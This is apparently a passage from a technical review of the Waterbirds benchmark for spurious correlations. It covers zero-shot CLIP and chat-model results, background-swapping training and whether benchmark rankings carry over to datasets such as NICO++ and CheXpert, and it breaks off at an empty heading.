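$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{ig}$$

Here $\tilde{n}_g$ is the effective size of the group, and the last term is the same allowance for small groups as in the original experiment. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is ordinary group DRO with that allowance.

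On the uncorrected Waterbirds data, PG-DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 91.0 ± 0.6%, compared with 90.7 ± 0.9% for group DRO. The difference is far too small to show that ambiguous backgrounds harm group DRO. The test set also assigns every picture to a single group, so the scores don't show whether PG-DRO does better on the ambiguous pictures.

PG-DRO's clearer advantage is that it needs no group labels for the training pictures. With labels for 5% of the validation set, or about 60 pictures, it reached 89.2%, while JTT scored 76.0% with the same share. Ghosal and Li also report that probabilities worked better than single group labels with every method they tried for estimating the groups. This may be mostly because a classifier trained on a few pictures is unsure about many ordinary backgrounds, not only wooded lakes, and a probability limits the damage when its best guess is wrong.

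Wang and colleagues handled mixed scenery with a stricter definition. They used a vision-language model to check each CUB photograph for water, and labelled the background as water if the model detected any. This gives each picture a single label, but it puts a bird in a wood with a small stream behind it in the same group as a bird on the open sea.

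## Models that were not trained on Waterbirds

Every network described so far was trained on Waterbirds pictures, even if only in its last layer. Researchers also use the test set on vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, mostly collected from the web. These models are tested zero-shot, without any training on Waterbirds. As Zaazou and Thomas point out in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), their scores are the same whether the backgrounds match in 95% or 100% of the Waterbirds training pictures. If such a model does worse on some groups than on others, the cause must be its pretraining data, the prompt, the definition of the classes or the pasted pictures themselves.

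### Captions and questions

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training adjusts both so that each picture's list points in nearly the same direction as the list for its own caption, and away from those for other captions. To classify a bird, a researcher writes one caption $t_y$ for each class $y$ and picks the class whose caption is the closer match:

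$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; \langle \phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_y) \rangle$$

Here $\phi_I(x)$ is the list for the picture, $\phi_T(t_y)$ is the list for the caption, and the angle brackets denote how closely the two lists agree in direction. *SAGE* uses two captions, "an image of landbird" and "an image of waterbird".

A multimodal chat model takes a picture and a written question, and replies in words. The question can include the dataset's definition of "waterbird". Captions like those above give CLIP only the word, which in everyday use may suggest ducks and herons more than albatrosses and auklets.

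Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, explain why CLIP might rely on backgrounds even without the Waterbirds training set. Many web photographs of gulls also show water, so training links the word "gull" to water as well as to gulls. The strength of the link depends on how much more often an object $x$ and a scene $z$ appear together than they would by chance:

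$$\text{PMI}(x, z) = \log \frac{p(x, z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

If 1% of photographs showed a gull, 10% showed the sea and 0.8% showed both, the two would appear together eight times as often as they would if they were independent. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) would be $\log 8$, about 2.1.

The background also seems to contribute separately to how well a picture matches a caption. Zaazou and Thomas made 300,000 pictures by pasting objects onto scenes, then compared each picture's embedding (the list of numbers a model uses to represent it) with the sum of the embeddings for its object and its scene. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. Comparable networks trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.72 to 0.75.

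### Why CLIP does badly on waterbirds

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, measured the zero-shot accuracy of two versions of CLIP on each group. One version has a ResNet-50 as its image network, and the other has a larger vision transformer, ViT-L/14. The study used 80 caption templates, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

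| Image network | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 44.9% | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 99.3% | 90.2% | 34.0% | 55.6% |

The ResNet-50 version has higher worst-group accuracy than the ViT-L/14 version, 44.9% against 34.0%, but it seems to depend more on the background. A mismatched background lowers its accuracy by 48.5 points on landbirds and 32.6 on waterbirds, compared with 9.1 and 21.7 points for ViT-L/14. The larger network still uses the background, since its error rate on landbirds rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when they are on water. But its main problem is that it predicts "waterbird" too rarely. It misses 44% of waterbirds even when they are on water, where the background matches the bird.

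A network trained on Waterbirds can learn the boundary between the classes from examples. In a zero-shot test, the boundary depends on the captions, and a poorly placed one can produce a low worst-group accuracy even if the background has little effect. Comparing accuracy on the same class of bird on land and on water is a better test of reliance on backgrounds, because the class definition is the same in both groups.

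The usual average, which weights each group by its share of the training set, is misleading here too, because neither model was trained on that set. It is 90.8% for the ResNet-50 version and 88.5% for ViT-L/14. Calculated from the table without that weighting, accuracy over all test images is 70.5% for the ResNet-50 version and 83.7% for ViT-L/14, which puts ViT-L/14 ahead.

Changing only the captions can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. In *WASP*, Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024) tested ViT-L/14 with captions that named only the class and found a worst-group accuracy of 35.2%. They then added captions of the form "a photo of a {class} in the {concept}", with concepts such as "forest" and "lake", and used the best-matching caption for each class. Worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3%, and average accuracy rose from 84.2% to 86.3%. Peng and colleagues' account suggests that this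 happens because a forest in the picture no longer favours either class when both classes have a caption that mentions a forest.

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, argue that CLIP associates "waterbird" mainly with water. With ViT-L/14, the caption "a photo of a waterbird" was closer on average to images of landbirds on water than to images of waterbirds on land. But their measure adjusts for how spread out each group's images are, and the landbirds cover more than three times as many species as the waterbirds, so they may seem closer to the caption because they are more varied. In results from Yang, Nushi and colleagues, ViT-L/14 labelled 34% of waterbirds on land and 10% of landbirds on water as "waterbird", so the bird seems to have mattered more than the background.

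### Newer and larger versions of CLIP

Larger models have not consistently done better. Peng and colleagues tested four sizes of CLIP without any correction for backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 34.6% for the smallest, about 51% and 53% for the middle two, and 41.3% for the largest, ViT-H/14. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports 31.5% for an even larger version, ViT-bigG/14, with the class names as captions. Zaazou and Thomas report 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, with average accuracies of 74.5% and 72.4%. These models were tested with different captions and pretrained on different data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of size.

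Peng and colleagues also tried to remove the background's influence without further training. They estimated which parts of a picture showed scenery, then subtracted part of the scenery's match score for each caption. They also combined the bird with other scenes and averaged the results. One version of the method raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 52.5% to 85.7%. The gain suggests that backgrounds cause many of the mistakes, but the subtraction may also correct a general preference for one caption, because that preference would also affect the scenery's score.

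*StarFT* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune CLIP on data other than Waterbirds so that it relies less on spurious features. In zero-shot tests on Waterbirds, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy fell from 61.2 points before fine-tuning to 49.9 points after.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on Waterbirds

Yang, Nushi and colleagues also trained CLIP on Waterbirds. They adjusted only the layers that convert the outputs of its image and text networks into lists of numbers that can be compared. For each method, they stopped training at the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

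| Method | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on Waterbirds | 90.8% | 44.9% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 54.4% | 96.8% | 58.1% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| CLIP's own loss | 81.3% | 77.1% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| New method, with background labels | 83.2% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 90.5% |

The paper's new method adds terms to the loss that separate the classes from each other and from the backgrounds. The paper emphasises the method's lead over ERM, which is 23 points for ResNet-50 and 32 for ViT-L/14. But compared with fine-tuning on CLIP's own loss, which matches pictures to captions, the added terms raised worst-group accuracy by less than one point, which is too little to show a benefit.

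The argument for the new method relies more on maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. With ResNet-50, these regions overlapped with the bird much more after training with the new method than after training with CLIP's own loss. The researchers acknowledge that such maps may not match what the model uses.

Zaazou and Thomas retrained CLIP's image network before giving it the Waterbirds task. They pasted each bird onto many random backgrounds and averaged the lists of numbers the network produced for these images, so that differences between the backgrounds largely cancelled. They then trained the network to produce this average for the bird on any background. A linear classifier on top of the retrained network reached a worst-group accuracy above 90%, even when every background in the classifier's training set matched the bird.

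Another of their experiments shows why a high score on pasted birds can be misleading. They replaced the averages with two arbitrary targets, one for each class. The network still reached 90.2% on the worst group of a task with pasted pictures, but only 11.7% on a task with real photographs. In learning to ignore the pasted backgrounds, it had lost much of what it had learned earlier.

### Giving chat models the species list

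In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models, Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Llama 3.2, in versions with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Their prompt included the dataset's published definition of a waterbird, which lists eleven kinds of seabird and six kinds of waterfowl. They then asked "Is there a waterbird in the image?" and required a yes or no.

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
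|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 96.0% | 64.0% | 81.4% | 94.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 99.8% | 77.4% | 13.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 70.9% | 39.0% | 79.9% | 94.3% |

Every model was less accurate when the background didn't match the bird, by 22 to 32 percentage points on landbirds and 13 to 46 on waterbirds. These drops are too large to be due to chance in the choice of test pictures. LLaVA reported a waterbird in 22.6% of the pictures of landbirds on water but only 13.2% of those of waterbirds on land, so the background influenced its answers more than the bird did. The models also differed in how readily they reported a waterbird. LLaVA missed many waterbirds even on water, while Llama reported one in 29% of the pictures of landbirds on land.

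A few of these errors could come from the question's wording, since "yes" is correct when the background photograph behind a landbird already contained ducks. But for this to explain all of Qwen2-VL's 32-point drop on landbirds, about a third of the water scenes would need visible waterbirds, which seems unlikely.

The species list also conflicts with the labels of the three mislabelled songbirds, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score only about 93% on waterbirds. Qwen2-VL scored 94.6% on waterbirds with water backgrounds, so it must have classified some of the songbirds as waterbirds, perhaps because of the water behind them.

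Hosseini and colleagues interpret the gaps as a clear sign of "residual spurious correlations" in the models, though they also warn that the models may simply handle artificial pictures poorly. That would lower accuracy in general, but it wouldn't easily explain why all three models did better on matching backgrounds, since every picture in the dataset shows a bird pasted onto a background. But a landbird on the open sea may look especially artificial, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely. The models are small and date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

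### Training on swapped backgrounds

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, from June 2026, compares zero-shot models with classifiers trained on Waterbirds. It also introduces AutoBackSwap, a training method that gives birds new backgrounds:

1. Label 287 training pictures by hand. The annotator divides each picture into a 16 × 16 grid and marks the squares that contain part of the bird.
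2. Train a small network on these labels to find the bird in every training picture.
3. Cut out the birds, and use an image-generating network to fill the holes they leave in the scenery.
4. Paste each bird onto a randomly chosen background, after rotating, resizing and shifting it.
5. Train the classifier on the new pictures with ordinary ERM.

One person labelled the 287 pictures, about 6% of the training set, in a little over four hours. In the third step, the method cuts out the bird using a strict threshold, so that little of the old background comes with it. It then uses a looser threshold to remove the bird from the background, so that no part of the bird is left behind.

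The method doesn't need to know which backgrounds show water. It picks one of the two classes with equal probability, then takes a background from a random picture of that class. About 95% of the waterbird pictures show water, as do 5% of the landbird pictures, so the chance of getting water is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

whichever bird is about to be pasted. The background therefore no longer helps to predict the class.

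The table shows worst-group accuracy for a pretrained ResNet-50, with standard deviations over five runs. For the last column, the training set contained only pictures with matching backgrounds.

| Method | Extra labels for training | All training pictures | Matched pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 ± 3.3% | 33.4 ± 4.4% |
| Group DRO | Groups | 82.2 ± 1.6% | 27.6 ± 3.8% |
| DFR | Groups | 90.7 ± 0.8% | 15.1 ± 1.9% |
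| Earlier background-replacement method | Exact outlines of all birds | 85.7 ± 2.3% | 79.1 ± 3.2% |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough outlines of 287 birds | 93.0 ± 0.9% | 92.2 ± 0.4% |

With all the training pictures, AutoBackSwap's 2.3-point lead over DFR is too small to be conclusive. Its advantage is clear when the training set has no mismatched pictures, because it makes its own. Its accuracy on all test pictures was about 95% in both cases. With a vision transformer as the classifier, its worst-group accuracy was 90.8% with all the training pictures and 89.8% without the mismatched ones.

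The hand labels can be rough, but they have to cover the whole bird. Accuracy fell only slightly when the labels included every square the bird touched, but fell sharply when they included only squares it filled. Grids of 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 were too coarse. The quality of the filled-in scenery mattered less, and replacing the missing part with the average colour of the background lowered accuracy by only about two points.

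Waterbirds is an unusually good match for this method because its test pictures are also birds pasted onto scenery. The method also requires knowing that the background is the problem. The researchers used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, but they had also looked at worst-group validation accuracy when choosing other settings, so group labels still influenced the classifiers.

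### Telling a model to ignore the background

The same study tested three zero-shot models. CLIP ViT-bigG/14 classified 60.0% of all test images correctly and 31.5% of those in its worst group. SAM 3 outlines whatever a prompt names, so the researchers gave it both class names and chose the class with the larger outlined area. It scored 64.1% overall and 38.0% in its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a chat model that reasons before it answers, scored 86.5% and 70.6%.

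The prompt for Qwen3-VL was the question "Does this picture show a landbird or a waterbird species?" followed by the instruction "Ignore the background". The prompt did not include a species list. The model's worst-group accuracy was slightly below that of a ResNet-50 trained with ERM on the full training set, and more than twice that of a ResNet-50 trained only on matched pictures.

The study reports that Qwen3-VL's scores fell significantly without the instruction, but it doesn't give the size of the drop. The instruction contains no information about which birds are waterbirds, so a large drop would suggest that the background had been affecting the answers and that a single sentence can remove some of that effect. The 70.6% isn't directly comparable with Qwen2-VL's 64.0%, because the model, the definition and the instruction all changed.

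CLIP's low score seems to be due more to this task than to unusual backgrounds in general. On Spawrious, which has generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery, the same version of CLIP had worst-group accuracies of 79.6% to 92.4%. The researchers suggest that this is because dogs are common in CLIP's pretraining data and breed is only weakly linked to background there. Another likely reason is that "corgi" and "labrador" are much more precise captions than "waterbird".

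### Is Waterbirds a suitable test for these models?

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues call the link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds contrived. The link exists because the training set is unrepresentative. They argue that such a set is useful for testing what a model learns from skewed data, but not for testing a model already pretrained on other data.

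The objection that Waterbirds is artificial is a good one against using the training set, but it is weaker against a zero-shot test, which uses only the balanced test set. A zero-shot model that associates waterbirds with water learned to do so from ordinary photographs, in which waterbirds really do tend to appear near water. The test is still artificial in its pasted images and its two broad classes.

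To build their own benchmark, Yang, Lee and colleagues searched existing questions about pictures for correlations that mislead models. They started with 11,225 questions that the chat model GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious features, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, a model might answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

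The researchers then generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it for each of 194 cases. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature. With so few pictures, some cases could pass by luck. A model that was right 70% of the time with or without the feature would show such a difference in roughly one case in nine, and each case was tested on three models. At that rate, fewer than 60 of the 194 cases would pass by luck, so many of the effects are probably real.

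None of the 15 models tested got more than 35.0% of the 124 original questions right, although random guessing would get 40.7%. The models scored 68% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The gap is this large partly because the researchers started from GPT-4o's mistakes when choosing the questions. The paired pictures are better evidence because they keep the question the same and vary the misleading feature.

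Hosseini and colleagues share some of these doubts about Waterbirds. They write that it fails to challenge chat models, but LLaVA's 13.2% accuracy on waterbirds on land seems to contradict this. Their main experiments use ordinary photographs. GPT-4 suggests items that often appear with an object, and an object detector finds the photographs that contain them. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the associated item was present and 67.6% when it was absent. For Qwen3.5, a newer model, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%.

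These gaps don't isolate the effect of the surroundings. A fire hydrant photographed in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden, so the missing street may not be what makes it harder to recognise. Hosseini and colleagues also report only the most influential item they found for each kind of object, which makes the average gap larger than it would be for a typical item. Waterbirds changes the background independently of the bird, which makes the comparison cleaner, but its task is much less realistic.

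The two teams also found that prompts don't reliably fix the problem. In Hosseini and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs, warning models about misleading backgrounds didn't substantially reduce the gap. Yang, Lee and colleagues had more success by asking GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16% to 42%, but that is still close to random guessing.

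Fine-tuning worked better. Training a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on generated pictures for some of the correlations raised its accuracy on original questions about the other correlations from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, which Yang, Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the model had been using the same shortcuts to answer many of them correctly.

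## Do Waterbirds results carry over to other datasets?

Few developers need to sort waterbirds from landbirds, so a high score on Waterbirds matters mainly if the same method also works on other data. Some general lessons from Waterbirds hold on other datasets, but its ranking of methods carries over much less reliably.

### The same methods on different datasets

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested about 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained three times with the best one. They released their software as SubpopBench, and other researchers have since used it to compare methods.

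*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that published SubpopBench scores on one dataset often didn't predict those on another. DFR, which retrains the last layer, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 91.0%. On NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in different surroundings, it scored 23.7% and came second to last.

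Bell and colleagues used Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$ to measure agreement between datasets. It is 1 if the scores on two datasets rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The table shows $r$ between Waterbirds and three other image datasets, calculated from the published scores of 19 methods that could use group labels. MetaShift contains cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. The last two columns show the results without one outlying method.

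| Compared with Waterbirds | $r$, all 19 methods | Method left out | $r$ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.38 | MMD | 0.70 |
| MetaShift | 0.40 | Learning from Failure | 0.59 |
| NICO++ | −0.15 | DFR | 0.18 |

MMD, which penalises differences between the groups' features, scored 83.9% on Waterbirds but only 24.4% on CelebA. The other 18 methods did fairly similarly on the two datasets. Leaving out MMD shows how much these correlations depend on single methods, but leaving it out after seeing the results can't prove that the datasets agree.

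The negative correlation with NICO++ is weak evidence that the two datasets favour opposite methods. If we treat the 19 methods as a random sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.33. Comparing the methods' ranks instead of their scores gives a slightly positive correlation, about 0.16, because ranks don't reflect how far DFR fell behind. Waterbirds scores alone would have been almost no help in choosing a method for NICO++.

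### Why NICO++ gives different results

NICO++ has 60 classes and six kinds of surroundings, such as grass, water and dim light, which makes 360 groups. Its 17,483 test pictures average about 49 per group. If a method's true accuracy on a group of that size is 40%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 7 points, and the worst-group score is the lowest of 360 such noisy measurements.

Some of the groups that determine the score seem to be much smaller. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, group DRO scored 33.33% on NICO++, ordinary resampling scored 35.56%, and the best method scored 37.78%. Three training runs that each scored either one third or 40% would give exactly these averages, which suggests that a few pictures decided the ranking.

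DFR may also have scored low on NICO++ because its new last layer has to distinguish 60 classes, and the validation set has an average of only 24 pictures per group. On Waterbirds, the layer has to distinguish only two classes, with 133 validation pictures per group. DFR's average accuracy on NICO++ was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM, so the loss was not limited to the worst group.

Yang and colleagues also tested the methods without any group labels. On NICO++, DFR then balanced the 60 classes, with about 145 validation pictures each, and its score of 38.0% was the highest of the 17 methods. It also ranked first on Waterbirds, with 89.0%. The correlation between scores on the two datasets was 0.39 with DFR and −0.12 without it, so its sign again depended on DFR.

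*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* reports a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% for DFR and 76.1% for group DRO on a subset of NICO++. In SubpopBench, which used the full version, group DRO was 14 points ahead of DFR. Which method works better on NICO++ seems to depend on how researchers divide it into groups.

The datasets also test different problems. Yang and colleagues distinguish four: spurious correlations, surroundings that are rare in every class, rare classes, and combinations of class and surroundings that never appear in training. Waterbirds has the first three, and NICO++ has the last three. The smallest training group in NICO++ is empty, so reweighting the training pictures cannot help with that group.

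In one study, balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those with rare classes. On average, accuracy did not change where some surroundings were rare, and it fell by 0.4 points where some combinations were missing from training. The success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles these other problems.

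### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues wanted to know which datasets are worth using to compare methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. They proposed that a good benchmark should meet three requirements:

- **ERM failure:** an ordinarily trained network does much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies.
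- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task. They train one network with ERM and another with a loss that gives each group equal weight, then measure how probable each network considers the correct labels of the worst test group:

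$$K = \log \frac{P\bigl(Y^{\text{wg}} \mid X^{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}}\bigr)}{P\bigl(Y^{\text{wg}} \mid X^{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}}\bigr)}$$

Here $X^{\text{wg}}$ and $Y^{\text{wg}}$ are the pictures and correct labels of the worst group, $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the reweighted network, and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is the ordinary one. If the reweighted network gives "waterbird" a probability of 80% for a waterbird on land and the ordinary network gives it 20%, the ratio of the two probabilities is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. A high $K$ means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot on the worst group. When $K$ is near zero, discouraging the shortcut makes little difference, and when $K$ is negative, the ordinary network does better.

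Mutual information, a simpler measure than $K$, captures how well the background predicts the class in the training data, but it depends only on the group counts. To show why this isn't enough, Bell and colleagues built two datasets with the same group counts as Waterbirds. Citybirds puts the birds in front of streets, downtown areas, farms and fields. Animals vs. Plants has photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent in place of the background. Mutual information is about 0.54 bits for all three datasets, but $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and Citybirds and only 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants, where a network can't easily tell which continent a picture comes from.

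$K$ also changed as expected when they altered Waterbirds. It rose when they made the background match the bird more often or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Replacing the reweighted network with group DRO gave nearly the same values of $K$ across their datasets (correlation 0.97).

They then calculated how well each pair of benchmarks agrees about the methods ($r$) and plotted $r$ against the pair's difference in $K$. Convergent validity is the steepness of the downward line through these points. A value of 0.41 means that $r$ falls by 0.41, on average, for each additional point of difference in $K$.

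| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups, ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

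NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47 and a spread between groups of 11.14, so its groups differ in difficulty, but discouraging the shortcut doesn't help on the worst group. ImageNetBG, which is based on the background tests by Xiao and colleagues, fails all three requirements. MultiNLI fails only on convergent validity. Waterbirds meets all three and ties with Citybirds for the highest convergent validity.

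On this account, the disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ is not evidence against Waterbirds. Their $K$ values differ by 1.79, one of the larger gaps in the collection, so a valid measure of reliance on shortcuts should rank methods differently than NICO++ does.

### How strong is the case for Waterbirds?

Citybirds is a weak independent check on Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues made it with the Waterbirds scripts and changed only the backgrounds, so it also has birds pasted onto backgrounds and the same group sizes. Results on the two datasets should agree closely even if neither is a good guide to results on ordinary photographs.

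An invented example shows how much a near-copy can affect convergent validity. Suppose a benchmark's correlations with four others are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and its differences from them in $K$ are 0, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.8. The fitted line falls by 0.31 per point of $K$. Without the first of the four, a near-copy with the same $K$ and nearly the same scores, it falls by only 0.15. Each line in the real analysis is fitted to fewer than ten other benchmarks, so one near-copy could change its slope a great deal.

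CheXpert would be a better check, because its $K$ is only 0.03 higher and its images are real X-rays. In the published SubpopBench results without group labels, the correlation between Waterbirds and CheXpert is 0.13, lower than the 0.39 between Waterbirds and NICO++. This comparison doesn't test the theory directly, because Bell and colleagues let methods use group labels. Without those labels, methods such as group DRO can only balance the classes, which helps greatly on CheXpert and much less on Waterbirds. Still, two benchmarks with almost the same $K$ can favor different methods under some conditions.

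The spread between methods on Waterbirds is also fairly small. A standard deviation of 5.31 points is well above the sampling error of a worst-group score, so the benchmark can separate good methods from poor ones. But the best methods are close together, and their scores changed noticeably when Bell and colleagues ran them again with the same library:

| Method | Waterbirds, published SubpopBench | Waterbirds, Bell and colleagues |
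|---|---|---|
| LISA | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Reweighting by group | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| Resampling by group | 77.7% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 84.8% |

LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of pictures, was 11 points ahead of resampling in the published results but only 1.4 points ahead in the new runs. Resampling scored 7.9 points higher in the new runs than in the published results, a gain larger than the standard deviation between methods in either set. Yet the published scores had an advantage, because Yang and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the settings for this comparison, while Bell and colleagues used validation accuracy.

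LISA had the highest score in the new runs, 87.0%, so DFR, the earlier winner with 91.0%, must have dropped by at least four points. On NICO++, focal loss, which gives more weight to pictures that are hard for the network to classify, came first in the new runs after tying for 15th out of 19 in the published ones. Some of the disagreement between datasets therefore probably comes from differences between runs. To separate the two, researchers would need to repeat the full comparison several times on each dataset.

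### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer with a new dataset calculate its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that performed best on it. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared it with using group DRO, which had the highest average over all benchmarks, and with using resampling, which had the highest average over only the valid ones.

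| New dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Closest benchmark | Its best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | CheXpert | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | Citybirds | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | Waterbirds | 88.5% |
| Coloured digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | Waterbirds | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | Coloured digits | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | MetaShift | 35.6% |
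| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | Citybirds | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | NICO++ | 59.3% |

Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from different parts of the world, with regions as the groups.

The closest benchmark led to the best choice for five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. In the four outright wins, the gain over the better alternative was between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The largest gain came from using Citybirds to choose a method for Waterbirds, which is a weak test of whether results carry over to new data. On MetaShift, the method chosen this way did 7.7 points worse than resampling. Even the closest valid benchmark was far from MetaShift, differing in $K$ by 0.62.

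The average over all eight datasets is 71.8% for the closest-benchmark rule, 72.3% for always using resampling and 71.5% for always using group DRO. A developer would have done slightly better by ignoring $K$ and using resampling every time. This fits another finding by Bell and colleagues, that a few methods, including resampling, reweighting and group DRO, did consistently well across benchmarks.

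These methods all need group labels. Calculating $K$ also requires them, because one of its two networks has to weight the groups equally. A developer with enough group-labelled pictures to calculate $K$ could use them to compare a few methods directly, without needing a benchmark.

### Lessons that hold on other datasets

Choosing settings by average accuracy also hurts worst-group accuracy beyond Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues found that on six other datasets, stopping training when average validation accuracy was highest gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower, on average, than stopping at the ideal moment. The loss was 30.9 points on CheXpert and 18.6 on CelebA, but only 1.9 on MetaShift, where the groups are less unequal.

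Stopping training when accuracy on the worse class was highest lost only 1.8 points on average, and it needs no group labels. Yang and colleagues call this rule surprisingly effective. But like the rule that compares the two classes' accuracies, it can miss a shortcut that lowers accuracy equally on both classes.

The benefit of better pretraining also carries over to some extent. Yang and colleagues tested vision transformers that were pretrained on increasingly large collections of labelled pictures and then given ordinary training. The largest collection, SWAG, contains 3.6 billion pictures from Instagram.

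| Pretraining | Waterbirds | NICO++ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 20.0% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet-21K | 69.9% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| SWAG | 82.7% | 50.0% | 48.7% |

More pretraining data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, NICO++ and a dataset of X-rays. The gain was much smaller on the X-rays, which look very different from most pictures on Instagram. The gains on Waterbirds and NICO++ are larger than most gains from specialised training methods.

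These methods can lower precision, the share of a network's predictions of a class that are correct, and tests on Waterbirds can miss this. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues found that ERM's precision on its worse class was 76.4%, while group DRO's was 61.5% and DFR's was 63.2%. Both methods correctly labelled more of the blond men, but also labelled many more people blond who weren't. On Waterbirds, precision on the worse class rose from 60.7% with ERM to 70.9% with group DRO and 77.5% with DFR.

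The balanced test set can produce this difference by itself. From the group accuracies that Le and colleagues reported for ERM and DFR, we can calculate precision, the share of "waterbird" predictions that are correct. On the test set, precision rises from 77.6% with ERM to 80.3% with DFR. With the groups in their training proportions, it falls from 96.5% to 86.1%, because landbirds on land are then so common that a few more mistakes on them outweigh the improvement elsewhere. A developer whose data are skewed like the Waterbirds training set should expect a result closer to CelebA's.

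### Accuracy on the line

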